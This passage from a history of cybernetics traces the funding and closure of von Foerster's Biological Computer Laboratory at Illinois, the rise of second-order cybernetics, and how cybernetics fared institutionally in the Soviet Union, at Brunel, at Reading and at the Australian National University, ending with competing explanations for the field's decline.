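| Air Force | 15 | May 1959 to September 1972 |
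| Public Health Service | 2 | July 1958 to April 1966 |
| National Science Foundation | 2 | March 1961 to December 1963 |
| Navy | 1 | January 1958 to July 1961 |
| Wenner-Gren Foundation (anthropology) | 1 | February 1965 to September 1966 |
| Office of Education | 1 | September 1967 to August 1970 |
| NASA | 1 | October 1967 to September 1968 |
| Army | 1 | March 1968 to August 1969 |
| POINT, a San Francisco foundation | 1 | September 1973 to August 1974 |

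Müller calls the Air Force and the Navy the laboratory's main supporters, but he lists the Navy only once. His list gives no sums, so the Navy's grant may have been large. After 1961, though, the laboratory depended mainly on a single sponsor.

Some of the early work would have made an engineering department proud. Paul Weston, a graduate student, built the numa-rete, a panel of photocells that counted the objects placed on it. A single row of cells shows how a network of simple neurons can count. Suppose objects cover cells 2, 3 and 4 and cell 7 in a row of ten. Each cell has a neuron that fires only if its own cell is dark and the next one to the right is light. Neurons 4 and 7 fire, one for each object, whatever its width. Because all the neurons work at once, a longer row takes no longer to count. This rule fails on a two-dimensional panel, because a row that crosses both arms of a U-shaped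 object would count it twice. Weston's machine handled irregular shapes well enough that he and von Foerster demonstrated it on national television.

Murray Babcock, another student, worked on hearing. The more precisely a device is tuned to resonate to one tone, the longer it takes to respond. To tell 1,000 vibrations a second from 1,004, it needs roughly a quarter of a second. Hutchinson's *"Nerve center" of the cybernetic world* reports that von Foerster and Babcock thought the ear did better than this rule allows, and guessed that it compared many points of resonance at once. Babcock built an analyzer with banks of filters working in parallel, and the Air Force paid for two studies of what it could do. But Müller says the laboratory never supplied a product that the military used or considered valuable.

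### Ashby as a professor

Ashby left England to become a professor of electrical engineering and biophysics at the University of Illinois. The university's archives date his appointment from 1960 to 1970, but Müller says he held a permanent professorship from 1961 and stayed until 1972. Umpleby says Ashby was invited at a 1961 BCL conference on self-organizing systems, which conflicts with a 1960 appointment. Hutchinson also gives 1970 as the year he left. Family considerations took him back to England, and he wrote to thank von Foerster for "the miraculous years of the 1960s."

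Ashby's students are better documented than the content of his teaching. Müller and Hutchinson describe von Foerster's courses in some detail but none of Ashby's. Klaus Krippendorff, who came from a German school of design, recalled in *Recollections of Heinz von Foerster, a Rhetorical Genius* (2003) that von Foerster suggested he come to Illinois to study with Ashby, and that this meeting set the direction of his work for years. Umpleby lists Krippendorff among the laboratory's graduates, along with Roger Conant, Alfred Inselberg, Crayton Walker and himself. Conant and Ashby published their theorem about regulators and models in 1970, so at least one of these students was doing research with Ashby by the end of his stay.

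Ashby's name appears on only one of the 25 grants, as co-investigator on a Public Health Service project that studied information in living systems from 1963 to 1966. The laboratory did not need him to bring in money, and he had little reason to organize a large group.

In its first decade the BCL was almost entirely a research laboratory. Students earned wages on research projects, but the laboratory offered them no course of study. They learned as apprentices, and some learned a great deal. Babcock's 1960 doctoral thesis described a machine made of artificial neurons in which signals passed more easily along the paths they used most. The laboratory's list of publications includes just over a hundred authors, with an average of six works each, and many of those listed only once are students who had written a final thesis.

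An apprenticeship works as long as the master is there and has a project to offer, but it does not establish what every student should know. A department that hired a BCL graduate could not tell from the degree whether he had studied nerve nets, many-valued logic or speech. Ashby had already written a textbook with exercises and answers, and in the 1960s he could have built a sequence of courses on it and examined students every year. There is no sign that he or von Foerster tried. The laboratory had few, if any, teaching obligations, and its sponsors were paying for research.

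### Heinz's seminar

The laboratory began teaching in 1968, when a group of students from several departments proposed a course on heuristics, or how people and machines find and solve problems. Von Foerster ran it with six colleagues, including the composer Herbert Brün, the biologist Humberto Maturana and John Lilly, who studied dolphins. Seventy students enrolled that fall. They had a large say in the course and had to make something together by the end of it.

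The students made *The Whole University Catalog*, an irreverent guide to the university modeled on the counterculture's *Whole Earth Catalog*. It sold for a dollar, and the profits went to a university program for educational opportunity. It also printed 114 people's answers to a survey about their interests, which included LSD, sex, Vietnam and "finding Nirvana". Parents' groups protested, and a state senator who was investigating campus unrest summoned von Foerster to a hearing. Hutchinson's *Of Phantom Limbs and Foreign Bodies* (2013) reports that von Foerster thought only tenure had saved his job.

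Each of the next three courses produced a book. The course on engineering ecology produced *The Ecological Source Book* (1970), and the one on cognition and computation produced *Metagames* (1972), a collection of games about politics and psychology. The last and largest book, *Cybernetics of Cybernetics* (1974), had 523 pages of definitions, reprinted articles and diagrams linking one idea to another. Many students attended year after year, whether or not they had registered, and called each course "Heinz's seminar".

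*Cybernetics of Cybernetics* is the closest the laboratory came to a textbook. Müller considers its definitions still valid, and teachers elsewhere have used reprints of it. Readers could begin anywhere and follow cross-references, whereas Ashby's readers had to do the exercises on one chapter before the next made sense. The laboratory's courses seem to have been exciting, and students clearly wanted them, but a student could take all four without learning to prove the law of requisite variety. Another university would have had trouble repeating them without von Foerster.

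### The Mansfield Amendment and the Air Force

People usually blame the laboratory's end on the Mansfield Amendment, named after Senator Mike Mansfield. It is Section 203 of the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 91-121* (1969), which took effect on November 19 of that year. It bars spending money authorized by the act on "any research project or study" unless the work has "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation."

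Since the act authorized money for one fiscal year, the section, strictly speaking, covered only research paid for out of the 1970 budget. The next year's authorization, the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 91-441* (1970), had a looser test, at least for research that contractors did on their own initiative and charged to the government. The Secretary of Defense had only to judge that the work had a "potential relationship" to a military function.

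The first test was also less strict in practice than it sounds. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, which Congress's auditors sent to Mansfield in June 1970, shows that the services reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects and disqualified 434. Those projects accounted for $8.8 million, or about 2 percent of that year's money. The Air Force disqualified 151 of its 1,896 projects, including a study of how to keep aircraft from hitting whistling swans and all but one of its nuclear physics projects. ARPA, the main sponsor of AI, disqualified none. The Defense Department gave reviewers no definition of a "direct and apparent" relationship, and officials told the auditors that the right phrases could make nearly any project look relevant.

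GAO also explains why 2 percent understates the effect. Projects usually received money in yearly installments, so a project that lost a small sum in 1970 might otherwise have gone on for years. The auditors also could not count the proposals that officers now discouraged before anyone wrote them.

The BCL seems to have survived the review. The Air Force planned to close nearly all its disqualified projects by the end of June 1970, but the laboratory's two existing Air Force grants ran until the end of September, and a third began on October 1. If these dates are right, the Air Force made a new grant to von Foerster almost a year after the law that supposedly cut off his funding.

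A change of staff may have hurt the laboratory more. Its grants came largely through the information sciences directorate of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, where Harold Wooster and Rowena Swanson knew the BCL group well. Ernst von Glasersfeld, who worked on language at the University of Georgia, had a contract from the same directorate that ran out in December 1969. He recalled that the office promised to renew it with more money. On January 6, 1970, he received a telegram saying there was no money. By July the directorate no longer existed. Von Glasersfeld thought Wooster and Swanson had lost their posts mainly because they were civilians in an Air Force office. The telegram came seven weeks after the Mansfield Amendment, so the law may also have contributed, but nobody has shown this.

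Von Foerster spent that summer looking for other sponsors. "Everybody in Washington fears being fired", he wrote in July 1970 to the logician Gotthard Günther, the BCL's other permanent professor, who was lecturing in Hamburg. He was also trying to get as many students as possible through their doctorates and into jobs, so that he would not have to pay them the next year. In August the Air Force refused to support Günther's next project, on logics with more than two values.

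The laboratory was already losing grants before the Mansfield Amendment. According to the dates in Müller's list, seven grants were running in the spring of 1968, five of them military, but only three were running on the day the amendment took effect. The others had reached the end of their terms. Two of the remaining three continued earlier work, but nothing had replaced the rest. Without the sums, it is impossible to say how much money the laboratory lost, but it had lost more than half its grants in eighteen months and was already in some difficulty when the law changed.

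### Seven proposals

Müller also lists the proposals that members of the laboratory wrote between 1970 and 1973. Comparing them with the list of grants shows which were funded.

| Date | Sent to | Subject | Sum requested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1970 | Office of Education | Storing and retrieving information by meaning | $139,000 | No grant |
| August 1970 | Air Force | Computers that answer questions directly | $69,875 for the first year | Grant from October 1970 |
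| June 1971 | Air Force | Continuation of the same work | $50,000 for the first year | Unclear; the existing grant ran to September 1972 |
| October 1971 | National Science Foundation | Planning for public computer systems | Not stated | No grant |
| February 1972 | National Science Foundation | "Cognitive Technology" | $917,841 over four years | No grant |
| June 1972 | Air Force | Computers that handle more than numbers | $99,906 | No grant |
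| June 1973 | POINT | *Cybernetics of Cybernetics* | $16,000 | Grant from September 1973 |

The 1972 proposal to the National Science Foundation was by far the largest. The foundation had asked for research on national needs, and the laboratory and its colleagues proposed a system that would help citizens and public bodies solve problems together. People would type questions in ordinary language at terminals in everyday places. The computer would respond with an answer or with another question that brought the user closer to one, and would add the user's question to its store of knowledge. The plan also included a network of several databases, so that no single computer had to hold everything.

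Müller and Hutchinson both see this proposal as an early version of the Internet. Von Foerster told Müller long afterward that the chances of success would have been "extremely good". That seems too optimistic. Weston had done serious work on getting computers to handle ordinary language, but the problem defeated much larger groups for decades, and the proposal's resemblance to the Internet does not mean it contained a way to build the system.

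The anonymous referees who judged these projects disliked them for different reasons. One, who worked on the physiology of perception, thought the proposed machines could not handle even the known range of human perception. Another, who seems to have been a computer specialist, wanted a different programming language. A third, probably a social scientist, doubted that a study of cognition would be very useful to society. A fourth, who knew the work on AI at MIT, found the proposal "so incredible that I hardly know how to describe my reaction."

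Each referee judged the part of the work that belonged to his own field. As far as Müller reports, none judged it as cybernetics, and it would have been difficult to find someone who could. A physicist who sends a proposal to the National Science Foundation can expect other physicists to read it. The referees may well have been right about the weaknesses they saw, but the laboratory had no body of qualified colleagues elsewhere who could have pointed out the work's strengths.

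Meanwhile, the laboratory was running out of money. In August 1972 von Foerster wrote to Günther that it had one employee left and that he was paying all its expenses, including her wages, himself. The last Air Force grant expired that September, and the BCL had no grant for eleven months. He then requested $16,000 from POINT for a book, less than 2 percent of what he had requested from the National Science Foundation.

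### What closed the laboratory

Writers date the end of the BCL anywhere from 1974 to 1976, because closing it took about two years. In May 1973 von Foerster learned that the only government office that had not yet turned him down did not intend to support him either. He told his wife, Mai, that he did not want to spend his last working years teaching E.E. 101, an electrical engineering course. In the summer of 1974 he told the department head, Edward Jordan, that he was retiring. The POINT grant ended on August 31, and he gave up his post that fall. The university archives took some of the files, other laboratories were offered the instruments, and the department let him keep an office where he could see his twelve remaining graduate students.

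Mai von Foerster's letters show that her husband had retired by October 1974, although Umpleby gives 1976 and von Foerster later remembered retiring on his 65th birthday, which fell in that year. By July 1975 she was urging him to tell correspondents that the BCL was closed, and Hutchinson dates the shutdown to that summer. Müller says the laboratory closed completely only two years after the retirement, when it closed even to doctoral students who had not finished. In 1976 a former student, Kenneth Wilson, published its collected works on microfiche.

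Müller concludes from the letters that the decline was "due to a lack of funding only". He has good evidence that money was the immediate cause, since von Foerster had plenty of ideas and was working past midnight on proposals, which were refused one after another. His argument explains less well why the refusals were fatal, and much of the evidence against it comes from Müller himself.

He writes that the laboratory was a "foreign body" in the electrical engineering department from the beginning. Jordan and the dean, William Everitt, had supported it in the early 1960s, and the university had profited from its grants. But when the grants stopped, the department did not even take on the laboratory's secretary. Von Foerster told his wife that Jordan sighed audibly with relief on hearing that von Foerster was retiring. Research at the BCL had also moved away from what engineers valued. Müller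 estimates that it produced fewer immediately useful results in its later years, as von Foerster became more interested in the theory of knowledge and in social problems.

The laboratory also depended heavily on von Foerster. Maturana told Müller that von Foerster could understand everyone there, but that they could not all understand one another. Maturana could not remember anything one would call a BCL meeting. "So he was the center of the BCL," he said. Müller found the same pattern in the members' citations. Pangaro (2003), in *Past-Future of Cybernetics*, remarks that to speak of the laboratory is also to speak of von Foerster. By 1972 Ashby was in England and Günther was working mostly in Germany. When von Foerster retired, no successor was available.

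The largest proposal gives a rough way to test Müller's claim. If the National Science Foundation had granted the full $917,841, the funding would have run from July 1972 to the end of June 1976, a few months before von Foerster turned 65. The BCL would then have needed a new grant and a new director at the same time, in a department that had made no commitment to replace him. He might have used the extra time to train a successor, but in more than ten years of generous funding he had not persuaded the university to set up a cybernetics degree or a chair that would outlast its first holder. A physics department can survive the loss of a large grant because it still has students to teach and posts to fill.

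Müller also suggests that the laboratory may have suffered from being too far ahead of its time. That may be true of the parallel machines, which other researchers took up later. But the claim is hard to check, because people tend to remember the ideas that were later revived and forget the rest.

### Observing systems

The laboratory's best-known idea came in its last years. In 1974, at a meeting of the American Society for Cybernetics in Philadelphia, von Foerster introduced the term second-order cybernetics. He called ordinary cybernetics the study of observed systems and second-order cybernetics the study of observing systems, meaning systems that include the observer.

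A thermostat shows the difference between first-order and second-order cybernetics. In first-order cybernetics, an engineer describes a room, a sensor and a heater, and asks whether the temperature will settle. But somebody decided that 20 degrees was comfortable, that temperature mattered more than humidity, and that the open window was a disturbance rather than part of the system. The engineer also watches the room and adjusts the heater until she is satisfied, so she is part of a loop too. A second-order description includes her and her reasons. In *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, von Foerster wrote that a cybernetician who enters his own domain "has to account for his or her own activity."

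This adds little for a heated room, which behaves the same whoever is watching. It matters more when the observer's description changes the thing described. If a therapist tells a family that the mother is always the peacemaker, the mother may behave differently the next day. Someone who ignores their own influence on the families they study will get such cases wrong. This probably explains why the idea appealed more to family therapists, whom von Foerster met after he moved to California, than to engineers.

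Others defined the distinction differently. For Pask, first-order cybernetics dealt with the purpose of a model and second-order cybernetics with the purpose of the person who made it. The biologist Francisco Varela contrasted controlled systems with autonomous ones. He and Maturana had developed the theory of autopoiesis, which holds that a living thing is a system that continually produces its own parts and boundary. A cell's chemical reactions, for example, produce the membrane that holds them together. The BCL published early versions of this theory. It has little bearing on observers unless combined with Maturana's further claim that an animal's nervous system responds to its own states and has no direct picture of the world outside.

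Von Foerster tried to express the idea mathematically. In a 1976 paper he argued that the stable objects we see are what remains when an observer repeatedly applies the same operations. To illustrate, if we halve a number, add one, and keep doing the same to the result, we approach 2. Starting from 10 gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on, while starting from 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on. The value we approach depends on the operation, not on the starting number. Von Foerster thought that what we take for a fixed object similarly depends on what we do as observers.

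A reader of Ashby would recognize the number 2 as an equilibrium, and the calculation as one of the easier exercises in his book. Only the interpretation is new, and the calculation does not prove it. Any starting number leads to 2, and if perception worked that way, people would see the same object whatever was in front of them. A defender could answer that the operation changes with the surroundings, but then the theory needs an account of how the surroundings affect the operation.

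The novelty of second-order cybernetics is also debatable. Glanville (2023), in *A Cybernetic Musing*, argues that several members of the Macy group already thought this way. Mead had suggested in 1968 that cyberneticians should apply what they knew about communication to how they communicated with one another. Ashby's account of memory had also given the observer a role, but he used the point to make observers more careful and then returned to studying the machine.

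### A society of a hundred

After the BCL closed, its former members made the American Society for Cybernetics their main home. A cybernetics luncheon club that met in Washington in the early 1960s had founded the society in 1964 at the Cosmos Club. The club's members included people from the Atomic Energy Commission, the Central Intelligence Agency, IBM and the computer maker Univac. Washington had recently been worrying about a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and now there was talk of a "cybernetics gap". The society held its first conference of its own in 1967 at the National Bureau of Standards.

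These founders already had good jobs, so they were not looking for posts in cybernetics. When interest in the gap faded, the society had no group of university members to sustain it. It lost its journal in the early 1970s, and then its officers in Washington quarreled. A rival American Cybernetics Association operated from Philadelphia for a few years until the two groups reunited, with the name of one and the bylaws of the other. The reunited society usually had fewer than 400 members.

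The BCL group kept going by computer for a while. Umpleby, by then at George Washington University, received a National Science Foundation grant for an electronic network where cyberneticians and systems scientists could hold discussions. For three years in the late 1970s, its members, most of them in the United States, exchanged messages over telephone lines. When the grant ran out, their universities refused to pay the telephone charges, another case of a group that worked well on outside money but could not get its own institutions to replace it.

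The network did help to revive the society. Its members elected Umpleby president, and after a planning conference in 1980 they began holding meetings again and repaired relations with their former journal, by then called *Cybernetics and Systems*. They also offered tutorials on first- and second-order cybernetics before other people's conferences. They hoped to start a scientific revolution in Kuhn's sense, in which a new set of assumptions replaces the old one.

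In 1987, at a conference in St. Gallen, Switzerland, the members decided to concentrate almost entirely on second-order cybernetics. They had a reasonable case, since cybernetics had never had an agreed core, and a society that taught one clear set of ideas might attract people who wanted to learn them. But the decision left little for anyone interested in control, information or simulation. Membership fell to about one hundred, perhaps a quarter of what it had been.

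Interest in second-order cybernetics was stronger in Europe than in the United States. A small society can keep an idea alive, but a hundred people spread over many universities could not support a labor market, and the society had no degree to offer newcomers. By 1990 some members wanted to stop making a revolution and start on what Kuhn called normal science, the routine solving of problems within an agreed framework. They had agreed on the framework by then, but most American universities employed nobody to do this work.

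## Where cybernetics lasted, and the explanations this tests

Some universities and academies outside the United States employed cyberneticians, and a few still do. The Soviet Academy of Sciences coordinated research on the subject from 1959, Moscow and Kyiv opened faculties with "cybernetics" in their names, two British universities ran departments, and the Australian National University opened a school in 2021. Calling cybernetics a "failed field" is therefore too simple. These cases also help test explanations for its failure elsewhere, because a cause that was equally strong in Kyiv and Illinois cannot explain why the outcomes differed.

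### The Soviet Union

From April 1952, Soviet scholars in the humanities published a series of articles calling cybernetics a pseudo-science. In *The Introduction of Cybernetics in the GDR*, the historian Jérôme Segal sorts their reasons into three kinds. First, the theory was American, and the automation that went with it reminded them of Taylorism, the minute management of factory work. Second, it relied on analogies and assumed an unpredictable environment, which seemed incompatible with dialectical materialism, the official philosophy. Third, it threatened particular sciences, since a self-regulating economy sounded like a defense of capitalism and Pavlov's theory of reflexes had no place for feedback.

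The campaign mostly left working scientists alone. According to Segal, they could study control and communication as long as they did not use the word "cybernetics". Shannon's theory came out in Russian in 1953 as a statistical theory of the transmission of electrical signals, and its translators did not use the terms "information" and "entropy".

The official Soviet attitude changed within about three years. Aksel Berg, an engineer and vice admiral, wrote a secret report on cybernetics, and the military came to see its importance. Wiener's public opposition to McCarthyism and nuclear weapons made it harder to dismiss him as an imperialist. In November 1954 Arnost Kolman, a Marxist philosopher, spoke in favor of cybernetics at a Communist Party academy. The next summer the country's main philosophy journal printed "The Main Features of Cybernetics", by Sergei Sobolev, Anatoly Kitov and Alexey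 Lyapunov. Kitov, a military computer specialist who had lectured on the subject since 1953, wrote most of the article and persuaded the other two, both mathematicians, to sign it with him.

They divided cybernetics into three parts: information theory, mainly the statistics of sending and processing messages; the theory of electronic computers; and the theory of automatic control, mainly feedback. Ashby's textbook came out a year later, and its subject matter fits this scheme only partly. The law of requisite variety could go under information or control, but his examples of the stickleback and the haunted house have no obvious place.

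Institutions followed quickly. The Academy of Sciences set up a council on cybernetics in 1959, chaired by Berg, and Khrushchev praised the subject at the party congress of 1961. The mathematician Victor Glushkov, who had read the 1955 article in Sverdlovsk, was mainly interested in what cybernetics could do for computing. He led the team working on the "Kiev" computer, and in 1962 his computing center became the Institute of Cybernetics of the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences. Its staff designed small computers for engineers, worked on the theory of automata, and automated planning in factories. One department came closer to Ashby's interests. Its research on biological cybernetics was run by the heart surgeon Nikolai Amosov, the kind of reader Ashby had written for.

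Official enthusiasm for cybernetics did not extend to its most ambitious project, Glushkov's proposed computer network for planning the Soviet economy. Alexander Gallus, who translated Segal's study, writes that Brezhnev's government diluted or refused one proposal after another.

Kyiv's state university opened a faculty of cybernetics in 1969, and Moscow State University opened its Faculty of Computational Mathematics and Cybernetics in 1970 under the mathematician Andrei Tikhonov. Soviet scientists could also earn higher degrees in mathematical cybernetics, an officially listed specialty that dealt largely with logical functions and switching circuits. Both faculties still exist, as does the Kyiv institute, which now bears Glushkov's name. Moscow's faculty awards degrees in applied mathematics and informatics, and Kyiv's has added "Computer Science" before "Cybernetics" in its name. Apart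 from work like Amosov's, these institutions have mostly taught and studied computing and applied mathematics.

East Germany followed the Soviet Union in first attacking cybernetics and later approving it. Walter Ulbricht, the party leader, praised cybernetics at the party's 1963 congress, and the country's main philosophy journal published almost 90 pieces on it between 1960 and 1971. Gallus reports that Erich Honecker, Ulbricht's successor, dismissed cybernetics and systems research as pseudoscience in 1971. But Segal describes 1963 to 1971 as a period of "degeneration and normalization", so in his view the decline began while Ulbricht still supported the field.

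### Brunel and Reading

In 1968 Tony Benn, Britain's minister of technology, backed a plan for an Institute of Cybernetics. Stafford Beer had promoted the idea while directing strategy for the International Publishing Corporation, which helped to pay for the institute. Brunel, a new university in west London, housed it. Its head, Frank George, was a mathematician and philosopher who had taken up cybernetics after reading Wiener at Cambridge (Elstob, 1998, *Frank George*). George held a full-time chair and Gordon Pask a part-time one. Within a few years the institute had become a university department that took only postgraduates, and according to Pask's obituary in The Independent, students came to him from many parts of the world.

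Brunel came closer than the other cases to teaching Ashby's subject. In *On Becoming a Cybernetician*, Scott (2019) describes being a psychology undergraduate there in the 1960s, bored by lectures on unrelated topics until a new lecturer introduced him to cybernetics. He went on to work for Pask and study cybernetics as a postgraduate. He learned from Ashby that the same laws can apply to any kind of system, and from Pask, Beer and George how to use models and analogies. He also studied set theory, logic and the theory of computation.

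The department lost its independence in the first wave of university cuts, in the early 1980s. According to Elstob, departments with fewer than about 15 academics were generally considered uneconomical, and cybernetics became a division of electrical engineering and electronics. George, who was over 60, left to write and edit journals.

Reading taught undergraduates as well, and its program lasted longer. The university had a professor of cybernetics from the mid-1960s, Peter Fellgett, who had worked on instruments for astronomers. Its department was still advertising itself in 2005, when the University of Reading's *Cybernetics Robot Rally* (2005) announced a race between robots that four teams of third-year students had designed. In the University of Reading's *BSc Cybernetics* (2016), the staff wrote that the degree covered both natural and technological systems, as Wiener's definition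 required. These are the modules that students entering in 2014 had to take:

| Compulsory modules | Credits |
|---|---|
| Programming, software and computers | 80 |
| Projects and project management | 60 |
| Control | 30 |
| Sensors, neural networks, and robots | 30 |
| Engineering mathematics | 20 |
| Signal processing | 20 |
| Cybernetics and circuits | 20 |
| Social, legal and ethical aspects | 10 |

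The other 90 of the 360 credits were optional, and a student interested in animals could choose neuroscience for 10 of them. Applicants needed good school results in mathematics and in physics or electronics, the preparation Ashby had told his readers they could do without. Two engineering institutions accredited the degree, and graduates could later apply to become chartered engineers. Students would have learned state-space methods, which descend from Kalman's work, in a module that also covered frequency response, an older way of analyzing feedback. Ashby's work could have appeared in the module on cybernetics and circuits, but there was little room for it elsewhere. This was an engineering degree with a good deal of computing. Which? University's *Cybernetics (Extended)*, a listing for another British degree, similarly presents cybernetics as an area of computer engineering.

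Reading's master's degree had almost no fixed content. According to the student guide *Postgraduate Courses*, students wrote a dissertation and chose 12 modules from a list of 18 that included biological cybernetics, robotics, bionics and terahertz technology. Two students could therefore graduate with only six modules in common.

In February 2015, after disappointing results in a national assessment of research, Reading's managers ordered a review of the School of Systems Engineering, which by then ran the cybernetics degrees. According to the University of Reading's *University Executive Board recommends major reorganisation of Systems Engineering* (2015), the reviewers thought nearly all the school's degrees had too few students, except computer science, which had nearly 60 percent of the undergraduates. The school had also lost £1.94 million in 2013–14. In July the university's council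 voted to close the school, as the University of Reading's *Major reorganisation of Systems Engineering activity approved* (2015) records, and the BSc in Cybernetics took no new students from 2016. The remaining work on cybernetics moved to a new Department of Bio-Engineering.

### A new school in Australia

The Australian National University (ANU) took up cybernetics out of concern about artificial intelligence. In 2017 Genevieve Bell, an anthropologist who had worked at Intel, started an institute there with Data61, a branch of the national science agency. Computerworld's *ANU plans boost to AI research* reports that its members planned to combine engineering and computing with anthropology, economics, philosophy and public policy. Bell said they would examine risk, indemnity, privacy and trust. The institute took its first 16 master's students in 2019 and later grew into the School of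 Cybernetics.

The school's only degree is a year-long Master of Applied Cybernetics with four subjects. It also offers a few short courses for government and business. The student newspaper Woroni counted 28 academic staff and 15 doctoral students in 2025. Australian students paid fees of A$37,710, but most had tax-free scholarships of A$34,000, so student numbers are weak evidence of how many people would have paid for the degree themselves. Woroni also repeated a whistleblower's claim that 91 percent of grades from 2019 to 2024 were high distinctions and that nobody failed. The university answered that small groups often get higher grades and that it had followed its procedures in appointing staff. It asked the newspaper to retract the article. In January 2026 the editors kept the article but amended it, and apologized for leaving out context about scholarships, staffing and appointments.

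It is still unclear whether the marking was too generous. Fenwicke (2025), a newspaper editor, asked the university for its internal correspondence about it, but the request is not evidence of a fault. The school's position has certainly weakened. Bell became the university's vice-chancellor in 2024 and resigned in September 2025. Like many others at the university, the school has had substantial budget cuts. In ANU's *VC's staff update*, managers proposed turning the College of Engineering, Computing and Cybernetics into a College of Systems and Society. ANU Observer's *College of Health and Medicine Axed as ANU Looks to Save* links the wider reorganization to savings of about A$100 million in salaries. By January 2026 the new name was in use and the school was still open.

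The school's central question is how people should live with machines that act on their own, which Mead and von Foerster would have recognized as cybernetics more readily than a control engineer would. Judging from its founders' plans, it teaches neither Ashby's subject nor computing.

### Money and hostile departments

People who worked in the field often blame its decline on lost funding. The Illinois laboratory did run out of grants, and Scott thinks that American money went to research with more obvious military uses, notably AI. In his philosophy dissertation, *Merging the Natural with the Artificial* (2015), Malapi-Nelson objects that the dates do not fit. Von Neumann and Wiener had left the Macy conferences by 1951, and the last conference was in 1953. Malapi-Nelson therefore considers classical cybernetics dead by 1954, before there was an AI program to compete with it. Minsky and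 Papert's attack on neural networks, which people often blame for the decline, came out in 1969.

His date is too early, because it puts the end of the field before Ashby's textbook, nearly all of Soviet cybernetics and all of the cybernetics at Brunel. But he is right that the loss of funds around 1970 cannot explain why so few universities created posts in cybernetics during the previous twenty years, when money was easier to get.

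Steady money helped cybernetics last in the Soviet Union, where the state paid for institutes, journals and degrees over several decades. The institutes outlived the state, but the funding did not produce an agreed core for the subject. Amosov's department studied the body while colleagues in the same institute designed computers, and in Moscow the subject was largely what Tikhonov's mathematicians already did. Losing official favor could still be serious for the field, as it was in East Germany.

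Brunel and Reading both suffered from cuts, but the cuts do not explain why each university gave up cybernetics rather than another department. Brunel judged departments by size, and cybernetics, which had no undergraduates, was likely to stay small. At Reading, managers expected computer science, which came from the same loss-making school but had the students, to produce a "rapid financial surplus" on its own.

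Hostility from established departments is a more plausible cause at Illinois, where the engineers never really adopted von Foerster's laboratory. Malapi-Nelson finds a similar resistance at the Macy conferences, where some natural scientists disliked giving up the exact terms of their own subject to talk to people from distant ones. The biologist Max Delbrück refused to come back. Scott gives a milder explanation, that most scientists are specialists who took what they needed from cybernetics and returned to their own fields.

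Soviet cyberneticians, however, had faced much worse. American professors might have thought cybernetics vague, but Soviet critics called it an enemy ideology in print. Those attacks failed because mathematicians and military officers wanted computers and automatic control, and cybernetics gave them a respectable way to ask for both. No American group of comparable influence needed the term for this purpose, since Americans could work on control in engineering departments and, soon, on computers in computer science departments.

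Brunel also helps test whether rival departments held cybernetics back, because a new university had fewer established departments to defend their territory. Cybernetics became a department there within a few years but disappeared in the first round of cuts. Elstob blames a rule about size rather than rival departments.

### Too little in common, or too much

Dent thought that the systems fields drifted apart because they started from different assumptions. Scott, who trained in cybernetics, disagrees. He thinks the fields' many vocabularies hide a shared structure of basic concepts, much of which is in Ashby. His evidence is the 1995 conference Einstein Meets Magritte, which he attended. Physicists, philosophers and artists in the main sessions struggled to understand one another. In a smaller symposium on complexity, about fifty biologists, engineers, sociologists, management scientists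 and others communicated well, and many of them drew directly on Ashby.

This is good evidence that Ashby gave people from different fields a common language, which was one of his main aims. It does not show that they agreed on fundamentals, since people who choose to attend a symposium on complexity have probably already read some of the same books. A department needs something narrower than a common language, because it has to decide what a student must know by the end of the second year. Brunel never had to decide this because it took only postgraduates. The University of Reading decided it for undergraduates by following what engineers expected, but hardly decided it for master's students.

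The Soviet article of 1955 officially divided cybernetics into information theory, computing and control. Each had its own methods, and a student could master one without the others. Official agreement on the contents therefore did not make cybernetics a single subject. Cybernetics still lasted in the Soviet Union, so a lack of agreed fundamentals cannot by itself explain its failure in the West.

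The historian Geoffrey Bowker, writing in 1993, looked instead at how cyberneticians made their subject seem universal. One method was to lend each other authority. Von Neumann used McCulloch and Pitts's model neurons to describe the design of a computer, and McCulloch could then point to computers as a reason to think of the brain as a machine. Each man's claim looked stronger because someone in a respected and distant field had used it. This is an effective way to spread an idea, but it also suggests why cybernetics had trouble establishing itself as a discipline. If it was about everything, no set of problems belonged to it, and a psychologist or an engineer who had borrowed its concepts had no reason to ask a cybernetician's permission or hire one.

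Joslyn and Heylighen, writing for the Principia Cybernetica Web, point to another difficulty, within the field. Most of its researchers trained in one specialty and then worked in another, learning only the cybernetics useful in those two or three subjects. Although they could recognize one another's interests, they did not share enough knowledge to examine one another's students.

Statistics is as universal as cybernetics, yet it has departments in most large universities. Biologists, economists and psychologists all need it, and they send their students to statisticians because the techniques are hard to learn alone. Ashby made his techniques easy to learn alone, which helped his readers but gave their departments no reason to appoint a teacher.

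The universal claims of cybernetics could also be an advantage. Because almost anything could count as cybernetics, Soviet scientists in politically risky fields, including genetics and mathematical economics, could work under its name. The Academy's council benefited because it could speak for a large part of Soviet science. But the name had brought together people who had little else in common, and geneticists needed its protection much less after Lysenko, whose followers had kept them out of biology, fell from power in the mid-1960s.

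### Improvised careers

The historian Andrew Pickering gives more importance to where cyberneticians worked. Carrigan (2019), in *Cybernetics and the dual-edged sword of disciplinarity*, quotes a passage from Pickering's book *The Cybernetic Brain* about the British group, who came from hospitals, research institutes and government laboratories as well as universities. Pickering writes that cybernetics could not impose standards on research or establish careers, and so "left enthusiasts to improvise careers much as did the founders". He also sees this as a strength, because people who were not controlled by a discipline could take their ideas in any direction.

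The freedom is easy to see in *Sketches of Another Future* (Pickering, 2010). Pask built Musicolour, a machine that turned a musical performance into a light show and stopped responding when the musician became repetitive, so the musician had to try something new. He and Beer also hoped to run a factory by connecting it to a pond, whose plants and animals would adapt to changes in the business as a good manager does. Pickering says they gave up because of the difficulty of "getting ponds to care about us". It is hard to imagine a doctoral committee approving the project or a department training twenty students a year to continue it.

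Pickering goes further and argues that British cybernetics was a different kind of science. In his view, physicists try to find out how the world is, while cyberneticians try to get along with systems that nobody can fully understand. If this is right, cybernetics lacked standard problems and answers because of the kind of science it was. He admits to having "gone native" and to choosing the strands of cybernetics that speak to him. Ashby's homeostat fits his account very well, but the textbook fits it badly, since it begins with machines whose every next step the reader can look up in a table, and prints the answers at the back. Scott complains instead that Pickering's treatment of Pask's later theory of conversation and of second-order cybernetics is perfunctory.

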